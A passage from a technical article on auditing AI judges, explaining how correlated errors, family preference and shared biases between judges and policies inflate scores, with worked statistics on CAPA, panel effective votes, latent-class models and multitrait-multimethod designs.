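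That remainder averages 4.8 points over all 50 combinations, and 6.6 points over the eight judges tested on AlpacaEval, which also supplied some of the questions Awuni and colleagues used. The two studies' results may be close by coincidence, because one measured self-preference only on worse answers and the other measured family preference on all answers. But both are compatible with a preference of around five points.

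Five points are enough to reverse the order of two similar policies. For a policy in training, the 34% is the bigger problem.

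## Measuring how far judges and policies make the same mistakes

Judges accept many wrong answers even when another model wrote them. One likely reason is that the judge would have made the same mistake. An auditor can check this by having the judge answer the questions itself as well as score the other model's answers.

### Coding the errors

For each question, the auditor records a 1 if a model's answer is wrong according to the reference and a 0 if it is right. Suppose the 100 finance questions in the invented audit also have a four-option multiple-choice version, and policy P and both judges answer it. P gets 30 questions wrong and each judge gets 20 wrong.

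| | P and judge A (same family) | P and judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same option | 11 | 4 |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Same option when both are wrong | 79% | 40% |
| CAPA | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the columns of zeros and ones:

phi = (share both wrong − error rate 1 × error rate 2) ÷ √(error rate 1 × accuracy 1 × error rate 2 × accuracy 2)

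For P and judge A, phi is (0.14 − 0.30 × 0.20) ÷ √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80), or 0.08 ÷ 0.183 = 0.44. Two weak models will often be wrong together by chance, so the formula subtracts the rate expected by chance (0.30 × 0.20). But phi can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate (the maximum here is 0.76), and it treats two wrong answers as the same mistake even when they differ.

The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong distinguishes identical mistakes from different ones. It excludes every question that either model got right, so two accurate models don't look alike just because they usually agree on the right answer. On questions with three wrong options, two models that chose among those options at random would match 33% of the time. The rate doesn't show how often both models are wrong, so it should be reported with the number of questions both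 got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both corrections in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies:

chance agreement = accuracy 1 × accuracy 2 + (1 − accuracy 1) × (1 − accuracy 2) ÷ (number of options − 1)

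P and judge A choose the same option on 75 questions. Chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 ÷ 3 = 0.58, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.40. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. If the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of their final choices. For example, two models that narrowly prefer different options, 51% to 49%, count as agreeing about half the time instead of never.

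CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If two models choose a wrong option that would mislead almost anyone, CAPA counts their shared choice as similarity between them. None of the three measures corrects for question difficulty.

The overlap translates directly into a misleading score if a judge accepts exactly those answers that match its own:

judge-truth gap = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where the policy is right and the judge wrong

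The gap is 11 − 6 = +5 points for judge A and 4 − 10 = −6 points for judge B. The judges are equally accurate, but the policy's estimated accuracy is 75% with judge A and 64% with judge B, while its true accuracy is 70%.

A real judge reads the answer and may reject it even if it would have made the same error itself, so the auditor also needs the judge's verdicts. Suppose judge A accepts 10 of the 11 wrong answers from P that match its own, and 4 of P's other 19 wrong answers. Its false-accept rate is 91% for the first group, 21% for the second and 47% overall. Of its 14 false accepts, 10 are for mistakes that it shares with P.

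### Evidence from large sets of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

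On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge by treating its answers as correct. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. The formula for the gap explains this, because a weak policy makes many mistakes that can match the judge's, while a strong policy is often right where the judge is wrong. These judges never read an answer, however, so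 the results may not carry over to judges that examine a policy's reasoning.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that did read the answers. Without an answer key, nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions as correct or incorrect. Each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge came from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them (average correlation 0.84). When adjusted for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

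This is good evidence that avoiding self-preference isn't enough, but the adjusted correlations may be somewhat too high. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the quality of the free-form answers, so the similarity effect may partly reflect real differences in quality. Goel and colleagues also point out that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do cleanly.

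They also divided 130 models into five groups of similar accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge picked the better answer in 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open-weight judges.

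Wrong labels could account for part of such a result. Suppose two judges independently give the wrong answer on 6% of questions, and 2% of the labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, both judges usually give the right answer and are both marked wrong, which alone produces a phi of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels made little difference. When the judges are accurate, the auditor should start by rereading the items on which every judge was marked wrong.

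### Hard questions or shared habits

Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the finance questions are hard, and P misses 50% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, while judge B misses 35% and 5%. If their errors are independent within each half, both miss the same 9 questions, and phi is 0.16. Difficulty could therefore explain most of judge B's overlap with P (10 questions), but much less of judge A's (14).

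The usual way to adjust for difficulty comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies to language models, the chance of a right answer depends on two numbers:

log-odds of a right answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The auditor subtracts the predicted probability from each result and correlates the two models' residuals. A positive correlation means that the models agree more than expected from their abilities and the questions' difficulty.

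In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied a closely related adjustment to the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used. Most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. This could mean that the models share few tendencies beyond having difficulty with the same questions.

But the estimates of difficulty came from the models themselves, which can hide shared errors. If every model in the sample makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the adjustment to OpenAI models alone, these models seemed nearly independent. Their excess agreement appeared as models from other companies were added to the sample. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough model of difficulty can explain away any overlap. They therefore recommend choosing a diverse set of models, deciding in advance what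 should count as difficulty, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Estimating difficulty from an outside group avoids the circularity, but it works only if the same items are hard for both groups. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the correlations among six leading models for difficulty as measured by their open-weight judges. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so the open-weight judges' results were of little use for estimating which items are hard for the stronger models.

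A wrong answer that the judge accepts inflates the score, whatever the cause of the overlap. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a judge from another model family may not share a habit but will probably make errors on the same hard questions.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common response to biased judges is to let several vote. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If *k* judges have errors with the same variance *v* and an average correlation of *mean phi*, the variance of their average error is:

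variance of the average = (v ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

For *n* independent judges, it would be *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The average phi was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges would bring that number closer to 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, but not above it unless the new judges lowered the average phi.

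The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people labeled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label served as the reference. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the labelers.

To estimate how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook each label for each of the others, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated the panel by drawing each judge's vote independently from those rates, 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel, a gap of 22 points (95% interval 19.5 to 24.1).

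All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items they chose the same wrong label, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. Belonging to the same model family explains little of this overlap. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average phi of 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

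Some of the shortfall may come from using the majority's label as the reference. On the most disputed items, many people chose a different label, and a judge that agrees with them isn't clearly wrong. But this can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three data sets, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. But each simulated human panel consists of ten labels drawn at random from an item's 100, which makes the simulated people independent of one another on every item. Their votes still count as fewer than ten because some items are harder than others. The human figure therefore measures how much difficulty alone reduces the effective number of votes, not whether people share habits as models do. A proper comparison would need votes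 from the same ten people on all the items.

### Panels compared with single judges

Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six data sets. Kohli reads this as a comparison with the average individual judge. The new results also favor the panel in that comparison, with an accuracy of 72.0% against an average of 67.5% for the nine judges. But the best single judge reached 71.8%, and on the other two language data sets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

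A panel of judges can outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. Together they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. An auditor also can't know which judge is best without checking them all against a reference. When there is no reference, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad judge.

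The effective number of votes also doesn't predict accuracy. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading judges had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven judges had 3.83 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, because it included weaker judges.

The average correlation between judges can fall while the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues changed labels so that half of their judges, those with strong position bias, appeared to fail together on certain items. The majority was then wrong on nearly all of these items, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's estimated number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Before trusting the average, the auditor should therefore check the correlation for every pair of judges and the items where the majority was wrong.

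Correlated votes also affect significance tests, because ten judges' votes on 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations. In one set of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant difference between right and wrong answers in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once. The simplest fix is to average the votes on each item, then calculate the confidence interval from the variation between items.

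Using the same judge repeatedly is even worse. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of 30 agents running on the same small model made back-of-the-envelope estimates. Averaging their estimates typically reduced the error by only 1–2%. If the estimates had been unbiased and independent, averaging would have reduced it by at least 57%.

Even decision models, which return probabilities and write no text, make many of the same mistakes as LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 of the most confident errors made by one such model, Jev. LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, while the expected rate was 50%, based on how often they gave that verdict on similar items. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

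### Estimating accuracy without a reference

Since references are expensive, statisticians have developed methods that estimate each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These methods, called latent-class models, treat the true answer as a hidden category. The best-known one, by Dawid and Skene (1979), starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each judge disagrees with that guess, recalculates the probable labels with more weight on the judges that seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

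Medical researchers often use a related method by Hui and Walter. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes its setting as two imperfect tests applied to two populations with different rates of disease. In an audit, the tests would be two judges and the populations two policies with different accuracies. For each policy:

share accepted by both = accuracy × (1 − false-reject rate 1) × (1 − false-reject rate 2) + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate 1 × false-accept rate 2

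Similar equations give the shares for the other combinations of verdicts. The six unknowns are two error rates per judge and one accuracy per policy. Each policy supplies three independent shares, so there are also six equations.

The method requires each judge to have the same error rates on both policies. This assumption fails if one policy makes more of the mistakes that a judge tends to miss. The method also requires the judges' errors to be independent given the true answer, because the equation multiplies their error rates.

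This second assumption fails in the following example. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Two sibling judges, built on the same base model, always give the same verdict, and each accepts 630 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones. A third, unrelated judge also accepts 630 of the right answers but only 60 of the wrong ones, independently of the siblings.

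| | Third judge accepts | Third judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both siblings accept | 603 | 207 |
| Both siblings reject | 87 | 103 |

The Dawid-Skene method sees only these four numbers. The siblings hold two of the three votes, so the majority always matches their verdict, and by that standard they never make a mistake. The method concludes that they are perfect and blames every disagreement on the third judge:

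| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 70% | 81% |
| Siblings: right answers accepted | 90% | 100% |
| Siblings: wrong answers accepted | 60% | 0% |
| Third judge: right answers accepted | 90% | 74% |
| Third judge: wrong answers accepted | 20% | 46% |

The third judge actually gives 870 correct verdicts, and each sibling gives 750. No test of fit would reveal the problem, because the estimates reproduce all four counts exactly. If the siblings agreed less than perfectly, the same error would generally be smaller.

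*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that positive correlation among medical tests makes all of them look more accurate than they are. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compared four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological response, so the statistical model included extra terms for their dependence. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst has to know which tests need such terms. For judges, a shared base model is an obvious reason to include a dependence term, but Kohli's results suggest that pairs from different companies may need one just as much.

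In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that assuming independence gave biased results but still did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. However, the two approaches give the same answer when siblings always agree and hold the majority.

### Modeling the errors that judges share

Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) add a term for each pair of judges that describes how strongly their votes depend on each other. They prove that if a method assumes independence, its error rate can stay above a fixed level however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance, because the method treats agreement on a shared mistake as strong evidence.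 A method given the true pattern of dependence can bring the error rate close to zero in the same situation, but in practice the pattern also has to be estimated.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on several hidden factors, including quality. Another might be length, if many judges reward long answers. The method uses how the scores vary together to separate factors that affect many judges from links between particular judges, such as sibling models. It then assumes that the strongest common factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly.

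CARE did well on 12 public benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models. Its largest gain was on a set of chat answers, where it reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting. Averaging the scores achieved most of that gain, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the average's. On five of the six benchmarks with yes/no labels or preferences, one of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method. But the better version varied, and on one benchmark the other version was right only 54% of the time, compared with 63% for majority voting. On a set of preference labels, the Dawid-Skene method was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for majority voting.

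These results count against Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can overcome the correlation between judges. The effective number of votes limits a plain average, but a method that identifies a shared bias can sometimes subtract it. Kohli tested several weighting schemes, but not CARE. When they were stable, those schemes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

CARE can correct an error that affects some judges more than others, or one that comes from a factor that influences them less than quality does. It treats the strongest factor as quality, so if length influences the judges more than quality does, it will report length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human-rated answers.

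No method that uses only the judges' votes can correct a mistake that every judge makes. Human ratings can expose the mistake, but only if some of the rated answers contain it.

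## Separating quality from method: multitrait-multimethod designs

A multitrait-multimethod design measures several characteristics of the same things, each in several ways, and compares the correlations between all the measures. Psychologists use it to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure or mostly reflects the type of test. An auditor can use it to check whether a judge's correctness scores depend on correctness or on a general impression that raises all of the judge's scores for an answer. Methods that use only the judges' overall scores can't separate the two, which is why CARE can report length as quality.

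*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the design for human traits such as honesty and intelligence. In an audit of AI judges, the traits are qualities of an answer, such as correctness and clarity. The methods are judges from different model families, human experts and automated tests. Each set of scores measures one quality with one method, and the variation that comes from the method is called method variance.

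### The matrix and its four criteria

The auditor correlates every set of scores with every other set across the same answers. The resulting matrix contains four kinds of correlation:

| Quality | Method | Example | What raises the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Judge A's correctness scores from two runs | Anything the judge repeats (reliability) |
| Same | Different | Judge A's and the experts' correctness scores | The quality itself, plus any method variance they share |
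| Different | Same | Judge A's correctness and clarity scores | A real link between the qualities, plus judge A's method variance |
| Different | Different | Judge A's correctness and the experts' clarity scores | A real link between the qualities, plus any method variance they share |

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria:

1. Scores for the same quality from different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
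2. These correlations should be higher than those between different qualities measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different qualities measured by the same method.
4. The qualities should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, which means different methods agree about a quality. The other three concern discriminant validity, which means scores for one quality are distinct from scores for others.

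Most of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined failed the third criterion. One dataset had peer ratings and objective measures of intelligence and effort for 166 people. The objective measures of the two traits correlated at only 0.10, but the peer ratings correlated at 0.66. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects the ratings of separate traits. The peers' intelligence ratings had a respectable correlation of 0.46 with measured intelligence, but they correlated just as strongly with measured effort.

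### A worked matrix

Suppose the auditor of the personal finance answers adds a sibling of judge A, built on the same base model. Both judges and the experts now score each of the 200 answers separately for correctness and clarity. The matrix below shows reliabilities in parentheses. The judges' reliabilities are correlations between repeated scores, while those for the experts' averages are estimated from how well the four experts agree.

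| | A: correctness | A: clarity | Sibling: correctness | Sibling: clarity | Experts: correctness | Experts: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correctness | (0.92) | | | | | |
| A: clarity | 0.72 | (0.93) | | | | |
| Sibling: correctness | 0.80 | 0.63 | (0.92) | | | |
| Sibling: clarity | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 | (0.93) | | |
| Experts: correctness | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 | (0.81) | |
| Experts: clarity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.24 | (0.81) |

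If the auditor had only the two judges, judge A would pass. Its correctness scores correlate more strongly with its sibling's correctness scores (0.80) than with the sibling's clarity scores (0.63) or its own clarity scores (0.72). The fourth criterion doesn't apply, because it compares patterns of correlations and two qualities have only one correlation between them.

Against the experts, judge A still meets the second criterion but fails the third. Its correctness scores correlate at 0.45 with theirs, which is well above the 0.14 between different qualities but far below the 0.72 between judge A's own correctness and clarity scores. With 200 answers, the 95% interval for the 0.45 correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.55, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this result.

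Noise can't explain the low correlation either. As Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, random errors limit the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here the limit is √(0.92 × 0.81) = 0.86. Dividing 0.45 by this limit gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.52.

The matrix also allows a rough estimate of how much of the correlation between judge A's correctness and clarity scores reflects a real link between the two qualities. The experts' scores correlate at √0.81 = 0.9 with their own error-free values, so judge A's correctness scores correlate at 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.50 with correctness as the experts assess it. For clarity, the figure is 0.48 ÷ 0.9 = 0.53. Without noise, the experts' scores for the two qualities would correlate at 0.24 ÷ 0.81 = 0.30. If this link were the only reason judge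 A's two scores correlated, their correlation would be 0.50 × 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.08. The actual correlation is 0.72, so the other 0.64 must come from something that affects both of judge A's scores but not the experts'.

A general impression would have this effect. If it affects both scores equally, it accounts for 64% of the variance in judge A's correctness scores, while the experts' assessment of correctness accounts for 25% (0.50²).

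An executed test can check whether the experts deserve this trust. For many of the finance questions, a program can recalculate the cost of the loan and compare it with the figure in the answer. Suppose the program's results correlate at 0.70 with the experts' correctness scores and at 0.39 with judge A's. Polished writing doesn't affect the program, so the higher correlation supports the experts' scores over judge A's.

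### Why the methods must differ

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between the two. Two sibling judges are close to the reliability end, so their 0.80 is more evidence of reliability than of validity.

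The reason becomes clear when the correlation is split into two parts. A loading is a number for how strongly a score depends on an underlying factor, such as a quality or a general impression. For two methods that measure the same quality:

correlation = product of their quality loadings + product of their method loadings × correlation between the method factors

For judge A and the experts, the first part is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 and the second is zero. For judge A and its sibling, the first part is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The remaining 0.55, more than two thirds of their agreement, comes from method variance that both judges share and has nothing to do with correctness. Without the experts, all of the agreement would look like evidence of validity.

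Campbell and Fiske describe a similar case in personality testing. Participants completed a questionnaire about five traits and also rated themselves on those traits. The two methods correlated at 0.52 on average for the same trait, but the same person had supplied both sets of answers. Peer ratings correlated at only 0.33 with the questionnaire and 0.39 with the self-ratings.

An auditor who has only sibling judges can subtract some of the shared method variance. A general impression raises both the siblings' correlation on correctness (0.80) and their correlation between correctness and clarity (0.63), so it cancels out of the difference, 0.17. This difference is evidence of relative validity, in Campbell and Fiske's terms.

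However, subtraction doesn't remove an error that affects only one quality. If both siblings overlook mistakes about compound interest, their correctness scores will agree more closely with each other but no more closely with their clarity scores. The difference grows, so the shared error makes the judges look more valid. Detecting the error requires a method that doesn't share it.

Experts can lose this advantage if they see the other scores. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a study of 124 trainee psychologists in which staff members rated each trainee after seeing the ratings from that trainee's teammates. On assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated with the teammates' at 0.71, while the trainees' ratings of themselves correlated with the teammates' at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske list the staff's access to the earlier ratings as one of several possible reasons for the higher correlation.

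People and judges may also respond to the same surface features. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of two answers matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. Agreement between a judge and human voters on such data is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Agreement with a program that checks the arithmetic doesn't have this weakness.

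### The factor model and its identification problem

Instead of comparing correlations by eye, an auditor can fit a statistical model that estimates all the loadings together. In the best-known one, the correlated-trait correlated-method model, each score depends on one quality and one method:

score = intercept + quality loading × quality + method loading × method factor + error

The qualities can correlate with one another, and so can the method factors, but the model assumes that no quality correlates with any method factor. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the covariances that follow from this assumption:

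Σ = Λ_T Ψ_T Λ_T′ + Λ_M Ψ_M Λ_M′ + Θ

Σ contains the covariances between the scores. Λ_T and Λ_M contain the quality and method loadings, Ψ_T and Ψ_M contain the covariances among the qualities and among the method factors, and Θ contains the error variances. The prime means transpose. The formula above for judge A and its sibling is one entry of this equation.

A model is identified if only one set of values fits the data. As a minimum, the data must supply at least as many variances and covariances as the model has unknowns. With *t* qualities and *m* methods there are *tm* sets of scores, so:

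known values = tm(tm + 1) ÷ 2

unknowns = 3tm + t(t − 1) ÷ 2 + m(m − 1) ÷ 2

Each set of scores has a quality loading, a method loading and an error variance, which make up 3*tm* of the unknowns. The rest are correlations among the qualities and among the method factors. The worked matrix has two qualities and three methods, which gives 21 known values and 22 unknowns, so the model has no unique solution. Three qualities and three methods give 45 known values and 33 unknowns. Two qualities and two methods are enough to apply the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but this factor model generally needs at least three of each.

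Even a design with three qualities and three judges can fail to separate quality from method. Suppose all nine sets of scores have the same quality loading and the same method loading. Every covariance is then the sum of a quality part and a method part. If we add 0.10 to every quality part and subtract 0.10 from every method part, the sums stay the same and the model fits equally well. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the qualities are closely related or the judges share a bias. Real loadings are rarely identical, but similar loadings still make the estimates unstable.

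Campbell and Fiske described this ambiguity before the model existed. One of their examples used verbal and pictorial questions to test knowledge of both mechanics and electricity. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the type of question for about 21% and the subject for about 11%. The general factor might have been real technical ability, or it might have come from something else the tests shared, such as the multiple-choice format or people's motivation. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret it without adding methods that differed more and traits that were less related. An error common to all AI judges creates the same problem, because it looks like a general factor of quality.

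Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call the model a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. Software often fails to find a solution, or finds one with impossible values such as negative error variances, even with simulated data that match the model. Researchers have proposed several simpler versions, but experts disagree on which is best.

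Marsh and colleagues' alternative keeps Campbell and Fiske's criteria but measures each combination of trait and method with several items. It first uses a factor model to estimate the correlations between the combinations, corrected for measurement error, and then tests statistically whether those correlations meet the criteria. Their example, with 18,047 students, uses school subject instead of method as the second dimension of the matrix.

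For judges, the several items could be separate criteria for each quality, such as "the interest rate is right" and "the total cost is right". Each criterion needs its own request, since scores given in the same reply may influence one another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six inexpensive judges score essays on five skills, either all at once or in separate requests. Separate requests lowered the median correlation between a judge's skill scores from 0.31 to 0.16, after adjusting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity.

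### Choosing one method as the reference

A simpler model, which the psychologist Michael Eid introduced, treats one method as the reference and describes the others in relation to it. With the experts as the reference, the equations are:

expert score = quality as the experts assess it + error

judge score = intercept + slope × quality as the experts assess it + method factor + error

A judge's method factor is the consistent part of its scores that the experts' scores don't predict. The experts have no method factor, so the model has one fewer method factor than methods, which is why it is usually called CT-C(M − 1). For the worked matrix, it has 18 unknowns and 21 known values, so it passes the counting test that the first model failed.

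According to *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, researchers usually choose the reference method on theoretical grounds, picking the one most likely to be valid or with the most direct access to what they want to measure. If theory gives no guidance, they tend to pick the method that differs most from the rest. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* cites a study of gifted children that used a battery of ability tests as the reference because the tests were more objective than ratings by the children, their parents or their teachers. For an audit, the reference would normally be an executed test for correctness, where one exists, and experts for other qualities.

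The choice of reference method affects what the results mean because, as *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* notes, the trait factor in this kind of model also contains the reference's own method variance. If the experts are too generous to answers that sound confident, the trait factor will include that generosity as part of quality, and a judge that correctly ignores confidence will seem to have a method factor.

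The count of unknowns is also a little misleading for the worked matrix. Without other information, the model must estimate the experts' noise from the weak correlations between different qualities, such as 0.14 and 0.24, so a small sampling error can change the estimate a lot. Entering the four experts' scores separately solves this, because the model can then estimate the noise directly from their disagreements.

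A larger version of the model gives each judge a separate method factor for each quality. *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* used it for ratings of children's behavior by mothers, fathers and the children themselves, with three items for each combination of trait and informant. In an audit, a correlation between judge A's method factors for correctness and clarity indicates a halo effect, while a correlation between two judges' method factors for correctness indicates that they misjudge correctness in the same way.

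The worked matrix gives a rough estimate of the second correlation. The experts' assessment of correctness predicts 25% of the variance in each sibling's scores, and the parts it doesn't predict correlate at (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.73. The auditor could calculate the same correlation for judges A and B. If it were much lower, judge B would be a more useful second opinion than the sibling, even if its scores agreed no better with the experts'.

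### Adding family preference

The models so far are almost no use for detecting family preference, because they explain correlations and family preference mainly changes averages. In the first round of the invented audit, judge A gave policy P about 0.6 points of extra credit. Suppose it now gives that much extra credit for both correctness and clarity. Since half the answers come from P, this adds 0.6² × ¼ = 0.09 to the covariance between judge A's two sets of scores. If those scores have a variance of about 3.4, as before, the increase adds less than 0.03 to a correlation of 0.72. A preference large enough to reverse the order of the two policies would therefore barely change the matrix.

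The remedy is to model the averages too, by adding the kind of judge-by-policy term that *Skewed Score* uses:

score = intercept + judge's leniency + slope × quality + method factor + judge-by-policy term + error

The method factor describes how judge A scores particular answers, regardless of which policy wrote them, while the judge-by-policy term describes how much higher or lower it scores all of one policy's answers. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains how to extend multitrait-multimethod models with further variables and crossed data, so such a term can be included. Separating favoritism from real quality in the term's estimates still requires the double difference or a third judge.

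Estimating the term separately for each quality can suggest where a preference comes from. Suppose the double difference between judges A and B is 1.3 points for clarity and 0.2 for correctness. The judges would then favor their own model families mainly for how those models write, and rewriting all the answers in a neutral style might remove most of the bias.

Existing data suggest there is room for such effects. Sunkavalli broke down the variance in scores from 12 judges, each of which rated 977 Portuguese essays three times. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance, and differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges rating particular essays higher or lower than their severity and the essay's average would predict. Students wrote all the essays, so none of that 14.3% can be family preference. If the same analysis were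 run on answers from several policies, a judge-by-policy term would show how much of this judge-specific variance depends on which policy wrote the answer.

### Uses on language models

Early multitrait-multimethod studies of language models tested personality rather than judging. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Because a model would otherwise tend to answer similarly each time, they varied the instructions and added short biographies for it to adopt, producing 1,250 sets of answers. Scores for the same trait had to correlate across the questionnaires, and those correlations had to average at least 0.40 higher than correlations between different traits. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better.

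However, both questionnaires are self-reports by the same model, so they are as closely related as sibling judges. A model that has learned to describe itself as friendly and organized may do so on both, regardless of how it behaves.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, from June 2026, compares methods that differ much more. The 25 models each answered 300 questions about their own behavior 30 times. Their answers yielded five traits, such as how guarded or wordy a model is. The models also responded to ordinary user requests, and 151 people and three LLM judges rated samples of those responses for the same five traits. Simple measures of the text, such as word counts, were a fourth method.

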